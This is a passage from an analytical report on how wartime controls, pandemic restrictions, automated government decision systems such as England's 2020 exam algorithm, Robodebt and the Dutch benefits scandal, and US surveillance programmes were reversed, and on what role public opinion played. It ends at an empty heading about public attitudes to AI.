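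The opposition to Britain's identity cards looks more like backlash than the American case does, since a small group organised openly against the cards themselves. Yet people had carried them for more than six years after the war without mass resistance, and the 1951 election was mainly about other issues. The public probably disliked being asked for the cards but didn't care enough to make any government act. The cards were abolished only after a court case drew attention to them and a new government with little attachment to them took office. Even then, part of the system survived, because many people's wartime registration numbers became their health service numbers.

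### British rationing

Rationing lasted even longer, and in some ways became stricter after 1945. The government rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had not done during the war, because world grain supplies were short and Britain had few dollars to buy food abroad. It stopped rationing clothes in 1949, petrol in 1950, sugar in 1953, and meat, the last rationed food, in July 1954.

The historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska argues that much of the Conservatives' recovery after 1945 came from discontent with austerity, especially among women, who did most of the queuing. Labour nearly lost the 1950 election and lost in 1951, although it won more votes than the Conservatives that year.

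But the new government, which had campaigned for an end to controls, kept meat rationing for another 32 months, so hostile opinion alone was not enough to end it. The Conservatives removed rationing food by food as supplies recovered. Public opinion probably made them keener to end it, but supplies largely determined when they could.

Britain's Labour government ended sweet rationing too early, in April 1949. Demand outran supply, so the government reimposed rationing in August, and it lasted until 1953. The American government had tried to restore control over meat in similar circumstances and failed within two months. Britain had the advantage of still rationing how much each person could buy, as well as controlling prices. The Ministry of Food was also the main buyer of livestock, so British farmers had much less to gain by waiting for a free market.

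The table counts months from the armistice of November 1918 or from Japan's surrender in August 1945.

| Measure | Months to removal | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board (US) | Less than 2 | War contracts ended, and the board had little legal authority |
| Federal control of railways (US) | 16 | Time limit in the 1918 law, which Congress chose not to extend |
| Price control on meat (US) | 14 | Producers held back livestock under a weakened law, and opinion then turned |
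| Most other price and wage controls (US) | 15 | The weakened system broke down after the release of meat |
| Identity cards (Britain) | 78 | New government, after a court case and a campaign |
| Food rationing (Britain) | 107 | Supplies recovered |

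## How did pandemic measures end, and did public opinion end them?

Most pandemic restrictions ended much sooner than wartime rationing had. The fullest record is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, whose volunteers coded the rules in 185 countries for every day from January 2020 to December 2022. Its stringency index, which runs from 0 to 100, averages nine scores for measures such as school closures, limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders (Roser, *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?*, 2021). Where rules differed within a country, the index uses the strictest region, so it can overstate how strict the rules were for most people.

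### How far and how fast restrictions fell

Nearly every government introduced strict rules within the same two weeks of March 2020, most of them before their country had recorded ten deaths. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to governments copying one another. Their policies then diverged. *Economic and social impacts of COVID-19 and public health measures* reports index scores of 93 for Italy in early May 2020 and only 33 for Slovenia from June. Worldwide, fewer and fewer governments used the costliest restrictions, although the number rose temporarily during the Delta and Omicron waves.

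Ireland had the strictest rules in the European Union in February 2021 and the second lightest of 185 countries thirteen months later, according to WLR FM's *Ireland has second lightest Covid restrictions in world, claims Oxford report* (2022). England ended its stay-at-home order in March 2021 and most limits on social contact that July. It brought back compulsory masks in December because of Omicron, then dropped its remaining restrictions in February 2022.

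Germany was slower. *Life With Corona* reported a score of 83 to 85 during the lockdown that began in December 2020, and The Local's *Does Germany really have the world's strictest Covid measures* (2022) reported that it was still 84 on the last day of 2021. By then, though, many of the strictest rules applied only to unvaccinated people.

Pandemic measures ended in large part because the threat passed. In a report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the Oxford team found that British restrictions rose and fell with cases, and especially with deaths, until the start of 2021. Most other countries did the same. Later in 2021, Britain had lighter rules than comparable countries and fewer deaths, despite more cases. The team thought its fast vaccination campaign probably explained this.

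Governments' willingness to impose restrictions also changed. Hale and colleagues report that, during the first year, governments trying to eliminate the virus issued each new stay-at-home order at a lower number of cases than the last. Governments trying only to limit its spread, including most in Europe and the Americas, waited until cases were higher each time. Perhaps politicians sensed that people would put up with less. Few people had been vaccinated by then, so vaccines can't explain much of the change, but increased testing might. Countries tested far more people in the autumn of 2020 than in the spring, so the same number of infections produced more confirmed cases.

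Ireland's experience in March 2022 was close to a test of whether people wanted restrictions back when infections returned. The number of hospital patients with the virus rose by a quarter in a week, to 1,569. Some people called for masks and social distancing, but the government did not reinstate any restrictions. However, only 52 of those patients were in intensive care, so the danger had not returned to its old level. The Irish could therefore have accepted the surge without having turned against restrictions in general.

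### American legislatures cut the powers themselves

Many politicians in the United States wanted to end the restrictions and also reduce the legal powers behind them. Before the pandemic, a governor could usually declare an emergency without the legislature's agreement and keep it in force for as long as seemed necessary. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* explains that lawmakers who disliked one order typically had to end the whole emergency or leave all of it in place.

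Elizabeth Platt and colleagues (2023) at Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research counted 1,531 state bills on emergency health powers between January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Legislatures in 43 states and the District of Columbia enacted 191 of them, about one in eight. Seven became law over a governor's veto.

| What the laws did | Number enacted |
|---|---|
| Regulated particular measures, such as mask or vaccine requirements | 163 |
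| Limited officials' emergency authority | 65, in 25 states |
| Stopped local governments from taking certain measures | 30, in 12 states |
| Strengthened public health authority | 17, in 12 states |
| Limited the enforcement of federal law | 5 |

Some laws did several of these things, so the rows add up to more than 191.

One of the three main devices legislators used to curb emergency powers was a time limit. Utah, for example, now restricts emergency orders to a set number of days (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022). In Montana, only the legislature can now renew an emergency, according to the Commonwealth Fund.

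Another device was the legislative veto, which lets lawmakers cancel an order by a vote the governor cannot block. Ohio adopted one in March 2021. Congress lacked such a power when it tried to end President Trump's border emergency in 2019.

The third device was to ban particular measures outright. Tennessee, for instance, prohibited its governor and health officials from requiring vaccination against Covid-19.

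A later study, led by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, also examined 65 laws, but a different set from the 65 in the table. Mello and colleagues selected laws from 24 states, passed between January 2021 and April 2023, whose limits continue after Covid-19. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of the study, *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024), four states had new bans on requiring vaccines or proof of vaccination, and five had banned mask mandates. Seven had limited officials' ability to close businesses, and eleven had limited their ability to restrict religious gatherings.

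Courts also cut emergency powers in some of the more than 1,000 rulings on Covid-19 orders that the Commonwealth Fund mentions. In one case described in *Reclaiming Public Health Authority*, the Supreme Court stopped California from applying its limit on gatherings in private homes to people who wanted to meet for Bible study. Federal judges hold office for life, so public opinion influences such decisions at most indirectly.

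The pace of legislation then slowed. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers (2024), in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, counted 42 further laws between May 2022 and October 2023, or two to three a month, down from about eleven a month before that. Twelve limited officials' authority and four strengthened it. Bills to weaken school vaccination rules mostly failed, and the researchers concluded that the tide had turned.

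In April 2025 Idaho passed a law that stops most businesses, schools and public bodies from requiring any vaccine or other medical treatment. That September, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end every vaccine mandate in the state. The limits on officials' powers that Mello and colleagues studied do not expire when Covid-19 ends. In states that have not repealed them, officials would have fewer powers in a new epidemic in 2026 than they had in 2019.

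The federal government was slow to give up its own emergency declarations. President Biden said in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, yet his administration extended the public health emergency in October and again in January 2023, as the Heritage Foundation's *Forging a Post-Pandemic Policy Agenda* records. The Senate voted 62 to 36 in November 2022 to end the separate national emergency. Biden signed a resolution ending it the following April and let the public health emergency expire in May. By then few Americans lived under any restrictions, and the declarations mattered mostly for things like hospital payments and telemedicine.

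### Why did the cuts go below the old level?

These state laws are hard to explain with a simple thermostatic model. Governors mostly used powers that had been in state law for years, so the use of emergency authority grew in 2020 but the authority itself did not. If people's preferred levels of use and authority had stayed the same, they would have wanted fewer restrictions but no change to the law. Instead, legislatures cut officials' authority below its pre-crisis level.

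Some laws did this more than others. A 30-day limit that lawmakers can extend still lets the state do everything it could before, and only changes who must agree. A ban on mask mandates stops everyone from requiring masks until the legislature changes the law. Mello and colleagues thought some procedural checks could be useful, such as making officials explain their orders, but objected to ruling out whole measures.

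One explanation is that people learned what the law allowed. Most Americans had known emergency declarations as a response to hurricanes and floods, and probably few realised that a governor could close churches for months. Suppose people wanted emergency authority at 40 on some scale and assumed the law allowed about 30, when it had always allowed 70. They would have been content in 2019. After seeing the powers in use, they would have wanted them cut to 40, which is below the old legal level but above what they had assumed it was. Thermostatic opinion can therefore push powers below their pre-crisis level if people had underestimated those powers before the crisis.

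The emergency laws themselves also gave people reason to object, because legislators had designed them for short, local emergencies and the laws set few limits on orders that affected everyone for a year or more. In North Carolina, the governor had lifted all statewide restrictions on the general public by the end of July 2021, but Republican legislators still wanted to curb his authority, according to *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response*.

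Party conflict is the most obvious rival explanation. According to a report in Medical Xpress (2021), Republican legislators in more than half of the states, "spurred on by voters angry over lockdowns and mask mandates", had passed laws to weaken health powers. But Utah, North Dakota, Tennessee, Montana and Ohio all had Republican governors in 2021, and Ohio's legislature overrode its governor's veto to pass the law, so Republicans were not simply attacking Democratic governors. The division seems to have been over what government should be allowed to do, with Republican legislators taking a much harder line than many Republican governors.

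Organised campaigns helped to spread that line. Huang Briggs and colleagues argue that a "vocal minority" gave "grassroots cover" to well-organised national efforts to limit health powers. They belong to a partnership that supports health departments, so they are not neutral. Still, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, did publish one on limiting emergency powers, and legislators in many states proposed similar limits within months of each other.

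Voters did not consistently support cutting emergency powers when they had the chance. In May 2021, Pennsylvanians narrowly approved constitutional amendments that limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. In November 2022, voters in Kentucky and Arkansas rejected amendments that would have let their legislatures call themselves into special session, a change that supporters had promoted partly as a check on governors in emergencies. Idaho's voters narrowly approved a similar amendment.

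Voters also generally did not punish the governors who had used emergency powers. Of the governors who sought re-election in November 2022, only Nevada's lost. Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan won by more than ten points, even though armed protesters had opposed her orders at the state capitol in 2020 and legislators had repealed the 1945 law she had relied on.

This record suggests that the public was divided over emergency powers, even though most people in the surveys had supported most of the restrictions. Some voters clearly wanted those powers reduced, which gave legislators a reason to act. But the typical citizen's opinion does not explain why some states cut them so deeply and others did not cut them at all. Republican strength in the legislature explains that better.

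### The child tax credit expired

One of Congress's most effective pandemic programmes, the expanded child tax credit, expired without a vote to end it. In March 2021 Congress raised the maximum credit, for that year only, from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also made the full credit available to families with little or no income, who had previously received only part of it or none. The government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments from July to December.

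Child poverty was 9.7 per cent in 2020, 5.2 per cent in 2021 and 12.4 per cent in 2022, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The expanded child tax credit did not cause all of this change, because other pandemic aid, including cheques sent to most households, also began and ended over the same period. Census researchers estimated that the credit's expansion alone kept about 2.1 million children out of poverty in 2021. Columbia University researchers, who estimate poverty month by month, found that the child poverty rate rose from 12.1 per cent in December 2021 to 17 per cent in January 2022, when the credit's monthly payments stopped.

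Polls showed no strong public demand either to end the expanded child tax credit or to keep it. In a Morning Consult poll for Politico in July 2021, about a third of voters wanted to make the expansion permanent and about half did not. Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, found majorities in favour of extending it. The answers depended heavily on the wording, which suggests that many people had no firm view.

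The outcome depended on a few votes in the Senate. In November 2021, the House passed a bill that would have extended the expanded child tax credit for another year. The Senate was split 50–50, and every Republican opposed the bill. In December, the Democratic senator Joe Manchin said he would not vote for it. He was worried about its cost and wanted the credit to go only to parents who worked. The expansion lapsed two weeks later.

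Tens of millions of families had received the payments, but they did not defend the programme as people had defended the Affordable Care Act in 2017. Opponents of that act had to pass a repeal, which gave its supporters months of warning and a series of votes to fight, while opponents of the child tax credit only had to wait for the payments to expire. Families had also received just six monthly payments, so they had little time to start counting on the money.

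If public opinion is thermostatic, people should have wanted more help for families after the expanded child tax credit expired. If they did, they put little pressure on Congress. In January 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 for a much smaller expansion, but the bill failed in the Senate that August. A July 2025 tax law raised the maximum credit to $2,200 but still left the poorest families without the full amount.

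### China drops zero-COVID

China seems the most obvious case of protest ending pandemic restrictions. Its zero-COVID policy aimed to stop every outbreak through mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns of whole cities. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Over the following days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and some demanded that Xi Jinping resign. The government abandoned most of the policy on 7 December and reopened the borders a month later.

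The policy was already failing, however. By late November, China was recording about 40,000 new infections a day, more than ever before. Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization said in December that the virus had been spreading intensively before the government eased its rules, because the controls were no longer stopping it. The government had begun to loosen the controls on 11 November, two weeks before the fire, by shortening quarantines and reducing mass testing.

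The cost was also becoming hard to bear. Guangdong province alone spent about 71 billion yuan ($10 billion) on pandemic control in 2022. The national economy grew by 3 per cent that year, short of the official target of about 5.5 per cent, and almost one in five young people in the cities was out of work in the summer.

Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Vietnam had, like China, tried to keep the virus out, but all gave up between the second half of 2021 and early 2022. There were protests in some of these countries, but their governments were mainly responding to more contagious variants and high vaccination rates. Hale and colleagues likewise attribute the end of such policies partly to how easily Omicron spread. China would therefore probably have had to abandon zero-COVID within months even without the demonstrations.

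The protests better explain why China ended zero-COVID almost overnight. A government free to choose the timing would hardly have chosen the start of winter, when only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. According to European officials, Xi himself gave both the protests and Omicron as reasons on 1 December, telling the president of the European Council that the protesters were mostly students frustrated after three years of the pandemic and that Omicron was less deadly. Local officials, unsure whether to enforce the rules or relax them, may also have simply stopped trying.

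A 2023 study in JAMA Network Open estimated that there were about 1.9 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the sudden reversal. Lockdown could not have prevented all of those deaths indefinitely, but a slower exit that began with vaccinating older people might have prevented many.

### What became of contact-tracing apps

Governments also introduced contact-tracing apps during the emergency and later switched most of them off. The apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and warned users if someone they had been near later tested positive. Many countries built their apps on a system from Apple and Google that kept these records on users' phones rather than in a government database.

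The apps varied greatly in usefulness. A 2021 study in Nature estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in about its first three months. Australia's app cost about A$21 million and found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. Australia shut its app down in August 2022. England and Wales followed in April 2023, and Germany's app stopped sending warnings at about the same time.

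Public opposition played only a small part in ending the contact-tracing app for England and Wales. In July 2021 the app sent almost 700,000 alerts in one week, and so many people had to stay at home that shops and factories ran short of staff. Some users deleted it. The government made the app less sensitive and kept it running for almost two more years, until few people were reporting test results. The app was easy to abandon because it worked only if people chose to use it, and no hospital or benefits office had come to depend on it. It also did not decide anyone's future, unlike the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020.

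Singapore's system was harder to avoid, because people needed the app or a token to enter most public places. The government had promised to use the data only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law within weeks that limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. When the government closed the system in 2023, it deleted the data except for the records from the murder case, which it kept indefinitely.

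## How long did backlash take against secret surveillance and automated decisions?

Singaporeans objected to police use of their contact-tracing data only once they knew about it. A secret or poorly understood system can run for years without provoking a backlash. The delay before a reversal includes both the time the public takes to find out and the time it then takes to get rid of the system.

### England's exam grades

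On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. The cancelled exams included A levels, which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding socially distanced exams if possible. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose calculated grades instead and wanted their distribution to resemble that of earlier years.

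Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the statistical model that then predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. The model used the school's past results and adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then gave out the predicted grades in order of rank.

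Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry. In recent years 10 per cent of its chemistry students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D, and this year's group has a similar record. The model gives this year's group two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teachers thought five students deserved an A, the third, fourth and fifth in the ranking get a B, however good they are.

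The model gave more weight to teachers' estimates for very small classes, because past results are a poor guide for them. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) quotes a press report that classes of five or fewer would get their teachers' grades, while classes of more than 15 would get grades from the model alone. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points in comprehensives and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

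Students received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed, almost always by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent, according to Ofqual. The teachers' estimates were generous and would have lifted the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. In tests on 2019 data, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 subjects, but a student could lose a university place over a single grade.

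Students demonstrated outside the Department for Education, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm, and lawyers prepared to sue. Williamson had tried to prevent a backlash by promising that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs how this failed (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). Ofqual published rules for the appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to object to them, although his office had agreed to them. Ofqual's board met at about ten, and by Sunday evening it had decided to abandon the model.

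On Monday, four days after results day, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that students would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

People had known something about the model for weeks. Ofqual described its approach at an event on 21 July, and on 27 July a *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) told schools that "a substantial number of students" would have at least one grade adjusted. Neither caused mass protest. The backlash began when hundreds of thousands of teenagers received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Ministers also had a recent precedent in Scotland, which had published its calculated grades on 4 August and withdrawn them a week later.

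Taylor told MPs that the fundamental mistake was believing the public would ever accept the system. He asked them to imagine 1,000 students, each with an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly in the exam and miss the grade. Under the model, 200 still had to miss it, but none had sat an exam that could justify the lower grade.

Giving in was easy because the exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, but it still caused problems. Universities had to find places for students they had just turned away, and grades in England did not return to near their 2019 level until 2023.

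Three-quarters of Britons told YouGov that the government had handled the A-level results badly, according to *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?* (Walker, 2020). Government approval fell to its lowest level of the year, though it remained higher than before the 2019 election.

Some of the anger rested on the belief that the grades disadvantaged poorer students, which was only partly right. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) identifies this perception as a key cause of the dissatisfaction, but notes that the regulators' analyses showed no widening of the gaps between groups. Taylor argued that the model had reduced private schools' advantage, compared with using teachers' grades alone. The regulators had checked averages closely but had done little human review of individual results before releasing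 them. All four UK nations used some kind of model, and all reverted to teachers' grades.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a budget measure and did not begin in an emergency. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It piloted the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016.

The system compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not produce payslips or bank statements, it spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

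Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work, and would demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

Before Robodebt, staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the new system could send that many letters in a week. Journalists were reporting wrongful debts by December 2016, and people shared their stories under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee both investigated in 2017.

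The scheme nonetheless continued for almost three more years. Each victim received a separate letter about a separate debt, often from years earlier, and many assumed the mistake was theirs. They had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes by asking a former employer for records that no longer existed. Ministers spoke about catching welfare cheats. When one woman criticised the scheme in print, the department gave a journalist details from her file.

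The government could also keep one person's successful challenge from helping others. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and so avoided the risk of a binding decision, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. The department could therefore drop one person's debt and keep sending letters to others.

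Test cases in the Federal Court finally forced the government to change course. In November 2019, days before the court declared one woman's debt unlawful, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to 373,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that income averaging would need a change in the law.

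Voters re-elected the government in May 2019, although Robodebt had been in the news for more than two years. Most people had never received a Robodebt letter, and the election was mainly about other issues.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case also started outside an emergency, although politicians were alarmed about benefit fraud after a 2013 scandal involving Bulgarian gangs. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent didn't pay their full share or a document was incomplete, officials often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share could have to repay all €10,000.

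People had written this all-or-nothing rule, which made small mistakes ruinous, and the courts had upheld it. The automated part was a risk model, introduced in 2013, that helped choose whom the authority investigated by scoring applications and sending the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Amnesty International reported that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why an application had scored high.

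In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to hundreds of parents connected with a childcare agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years trying to find out why. The authority withheld documents, and when some parents eventually received their files, officials had blacked out many of the pages. Parents with a fraud label could not get an ordinary repayment plan, and friends or employers could easily assume that a family in such trouble had cheated. Many victims had foreign backgrounds and low incomes.

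The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in August 2017. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, along with two persistent members of parliament, then uncovered much of the rest. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its earlier reading of the law, which had required the authority to reclaim everything over a small error. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 described "unprecedented injustice", and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month.

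The resignation had limited electoral consequences. Rutte's party came first again in March 2021, and he remained prime minister. Many parents were still waiting for compensation years later. In both this case and Robodebt, courts, journalists and a few legislators were the main check on the government, and the public became angry late.

### American surveillance after September 2001

Surveillance is even harder to challenge, because people may never learn that a government has watched them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted several new programmes in secret or with little publicity.

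Congress stopped Total Information Awareness less than a year after the first major report on it. The Pentagon's research agency started the project in early 2002 to develop tools for finding signs of terrorism in huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases. The New York Times described it that November. The project was an easy target because its head, John Poindexter, had been at the centre of the Iran–Contra scandal in the 1980s, and its logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking out over the globe. His office then planned a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and he resigned in August 2003. Congress cut off most of the project's money that September, but the National Journal later reported that parts of the research had moved to intelligence agencies under other names.

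The collection of phone records lasted much longer. From October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) gathered records of Americans' calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations but not what people said. In June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It required Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls.

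Snowden's disclosures are a rare chance to see what happens when the public suddenly learns about an old policy. For years the Pew Research Center had asked Americans whether they worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. The question comes close to measuring the relative preference.

| Date | Gone too far | Not gone far enough |
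|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013, a month after the disclosures | 47% | 35% |
| January 2015, after attacks in Paris | 37% | 49% |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 28% | 56% |

Between 2010 and 2013, the balance of opinion moved 27 points against the government's policies, though the NSA had been collecting phone records throughout. People seem to have reacted to learning how much surveillance there was. The disclosures may not explain the whole change, because almost three years separated the two polls and fear of terrorism could have faded.

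Opinion on the surveillance itself moved more slowly. In July 2013, 50 per cent of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44 per cent disapproved. By January 2014, after months of further revelations, 40 per cent approved and 53 per cent disapproved.

In July 2013, when the public was most worried about civil liberties, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against cutting off funding for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Congress did not pass a law to end bulk collection until June 2015, when more Americans again thought that anti-terrorism policies did not go far enough. The law that the government had relied on was expiring that month, and an appeals court had ruled in May that it had never authorised bulk collection, so members who wanted to keep any version of the power had to vote for a new law. The new law left the records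 with phone companies and let the NSA search them with a court's approval.

In 2014, an independent oversight board had found no instance in which the programme's phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

### The power that outlived its disclosure

The outcome was very different for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government also collects the messages Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

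The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces Section 702 back to surveillance that President George W. Bush ordered after September 2001, outside the existing legal framework. The public learned about it in 2005. The administration then went to the surveillance court, which at first approved a broad programme but in May 2007 insisted on ruling on each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 in July 2008. Disclosure had led Congress to legalise much of what the government had been doing.

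Section 702 has a sunset clause, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, a programme that operated under Section 702, in the same week as the phone records programme, but only the phone records programme ended. That programme collected the records of ordinary Americans and produced few results. Section 702 is aimed at foreigners, and the government says it contributes to more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

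Critics' proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in April 2024 on a tied House vote of 212 to 212. Congress did tighten the FBI's internal rules. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the bureau's searches for Americans' communications fell 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the power remained available.

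Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the public had not turned against it. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* had observed that surveillance was probably last a mainstream topic in 2013. After several short extensions, Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking his opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the power refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job.

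The lapse did not stop the surveillance either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that they would generally need a court order for each target, and they had 349,823 targets in 2025.

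In November 2026, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrived (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Congress had not decided by 18 November, and Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

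### Why agencies cancel automated systems

Famous scandals may give a misleading picture of how automated systems usually end. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University looked for less prominent cases. It found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Europe and the United States had cancelled or suspended. Their uses included detecting benefit fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk.

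The most common reason, for about half of the systems, was the agency's own doubt that the system was effective. Criticism from campaigners, press investigations and legal action were also common, and a system often faced several of these pressures.

Hackney council in London tried out a system for identifying families who might need help, but ended the trial because the data were poor and the system had not produced the expected benefits. Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, from 2015 until August 2020, when it abandoned the tool because campaigners had sued. The applicants were foreigners, so they could not have voted against the government even if they had known how the tool worked.

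The study suggests that agencies may be more likely to cancel a system because it performs poorly than because the public opposes it. If so, public opposition would offer little protection against a system that works well for the agency but treats people unfairly. The sample includes only cancelled systems, so it can't show whether protest makes cancellation more likely. Protest might be just as common against systems that agencies kept.

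### What determined the speed?

In the table, the first delay runs from the start of a measure until the public learned of it or its harm. The second runs from then until the government stopped the measure or passed a law to end it.

| Measure | Delay before the public knew | Further delay before reversal | Alternative available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades (England) | None after results day | 4 days | Teachers' grades, already collected |
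| Total Information Awareness (US) | 10 months | 11 months | Not needed, as the project was still research |
| Robodebt (Australia) | 17 months | 35 months | Checking people's actual earnings |
| Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | About 4 years | 26 months | Reclaiming only the amount overpaid |
| Bulk phone records (US) | Almost 12 years | 24 months | Searching records held by phone companies |
| Section 702 and its predecessor (US) | About 4 years | No reversal after 21 years | A court order for each target |

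Visibility, concentrated harm and a ready alternative explain much of the differences in timing. All three were present with the exam grades: students learned of the harm together, it fell on a group whose parents and teachers could speak for them, and replacement grades were already available. None is present to the same degree with Section 702. Few people ever discover that an agency has read their messages, and officials consider separate court orders for hundreds of thousands of targets unworkable.

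The strength of public opinion explains less, at least for surveillance. The phone programme and Section 702 became public together, and what happened to each depended more on how useful it was to the government. The phone programme also survived a close vote in 2013 and ended in 2015, after public opinion had shifted back towards security.

Total Information Awareness fits this pattern less well. It had no identifiable victims, yet it ended within a year of becoming widely known. It was easier to stop because opponents attacked it before any agency relied on it, and Congress could end it simply by withholding money. The case suggests that backlash can succeed without anyone having been harmed if people learn of a project while it is still easy to cancel. However, some of the research continued in secret, so the reversal was less complete than it looked.

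Robodebt is a more serious problem for the explanation. The public knew about it, hundreds of thousands of people had received demands, and staff could have gone back to checking actual earnings, yet it lasted another three years. Its victims were numerous but isolated, and many people were ready to believe the victims had cheated. An available alternative is also of limited use if those in charge don't want to pay for it, and the government had already counted the money it expected to recover in its budgets.

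Like England, the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification offered around the world, cancelled its exams in 2020. It gave about 170,000 students calculated grades on 5 July, and many were furious. Although the organisation already had their teachers' predictions and their coursework, it waited six weeks to make a substantial concession, which it announced on the day England gave way. Its students were spread over many countries, and no single group of voters could threaten the people who had set the grades. Visible harm that affects many people at once seems to produce a quick reversal mainly when the victims can put pressure on whoever is responsible.

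These explanations are hard to separate from the strength of public opinion. Visibility, for example, may have mattered partly because people felt more strongly about the exam grades when they could see the harm. Comparable polls taken while Robodebt or the Dutch benefits rule was in force would help to settle this, but most of the polling was about the scandals after they broke.

The delays in the table are also probably shorter than is typical, because all six measures became public and five of them ended. The table can't include a system that an agency still keeps secret, however long it has been running, or one whose victims still believe that the mistake was theirs.

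## Is the public turning against AI, and has policy followed?

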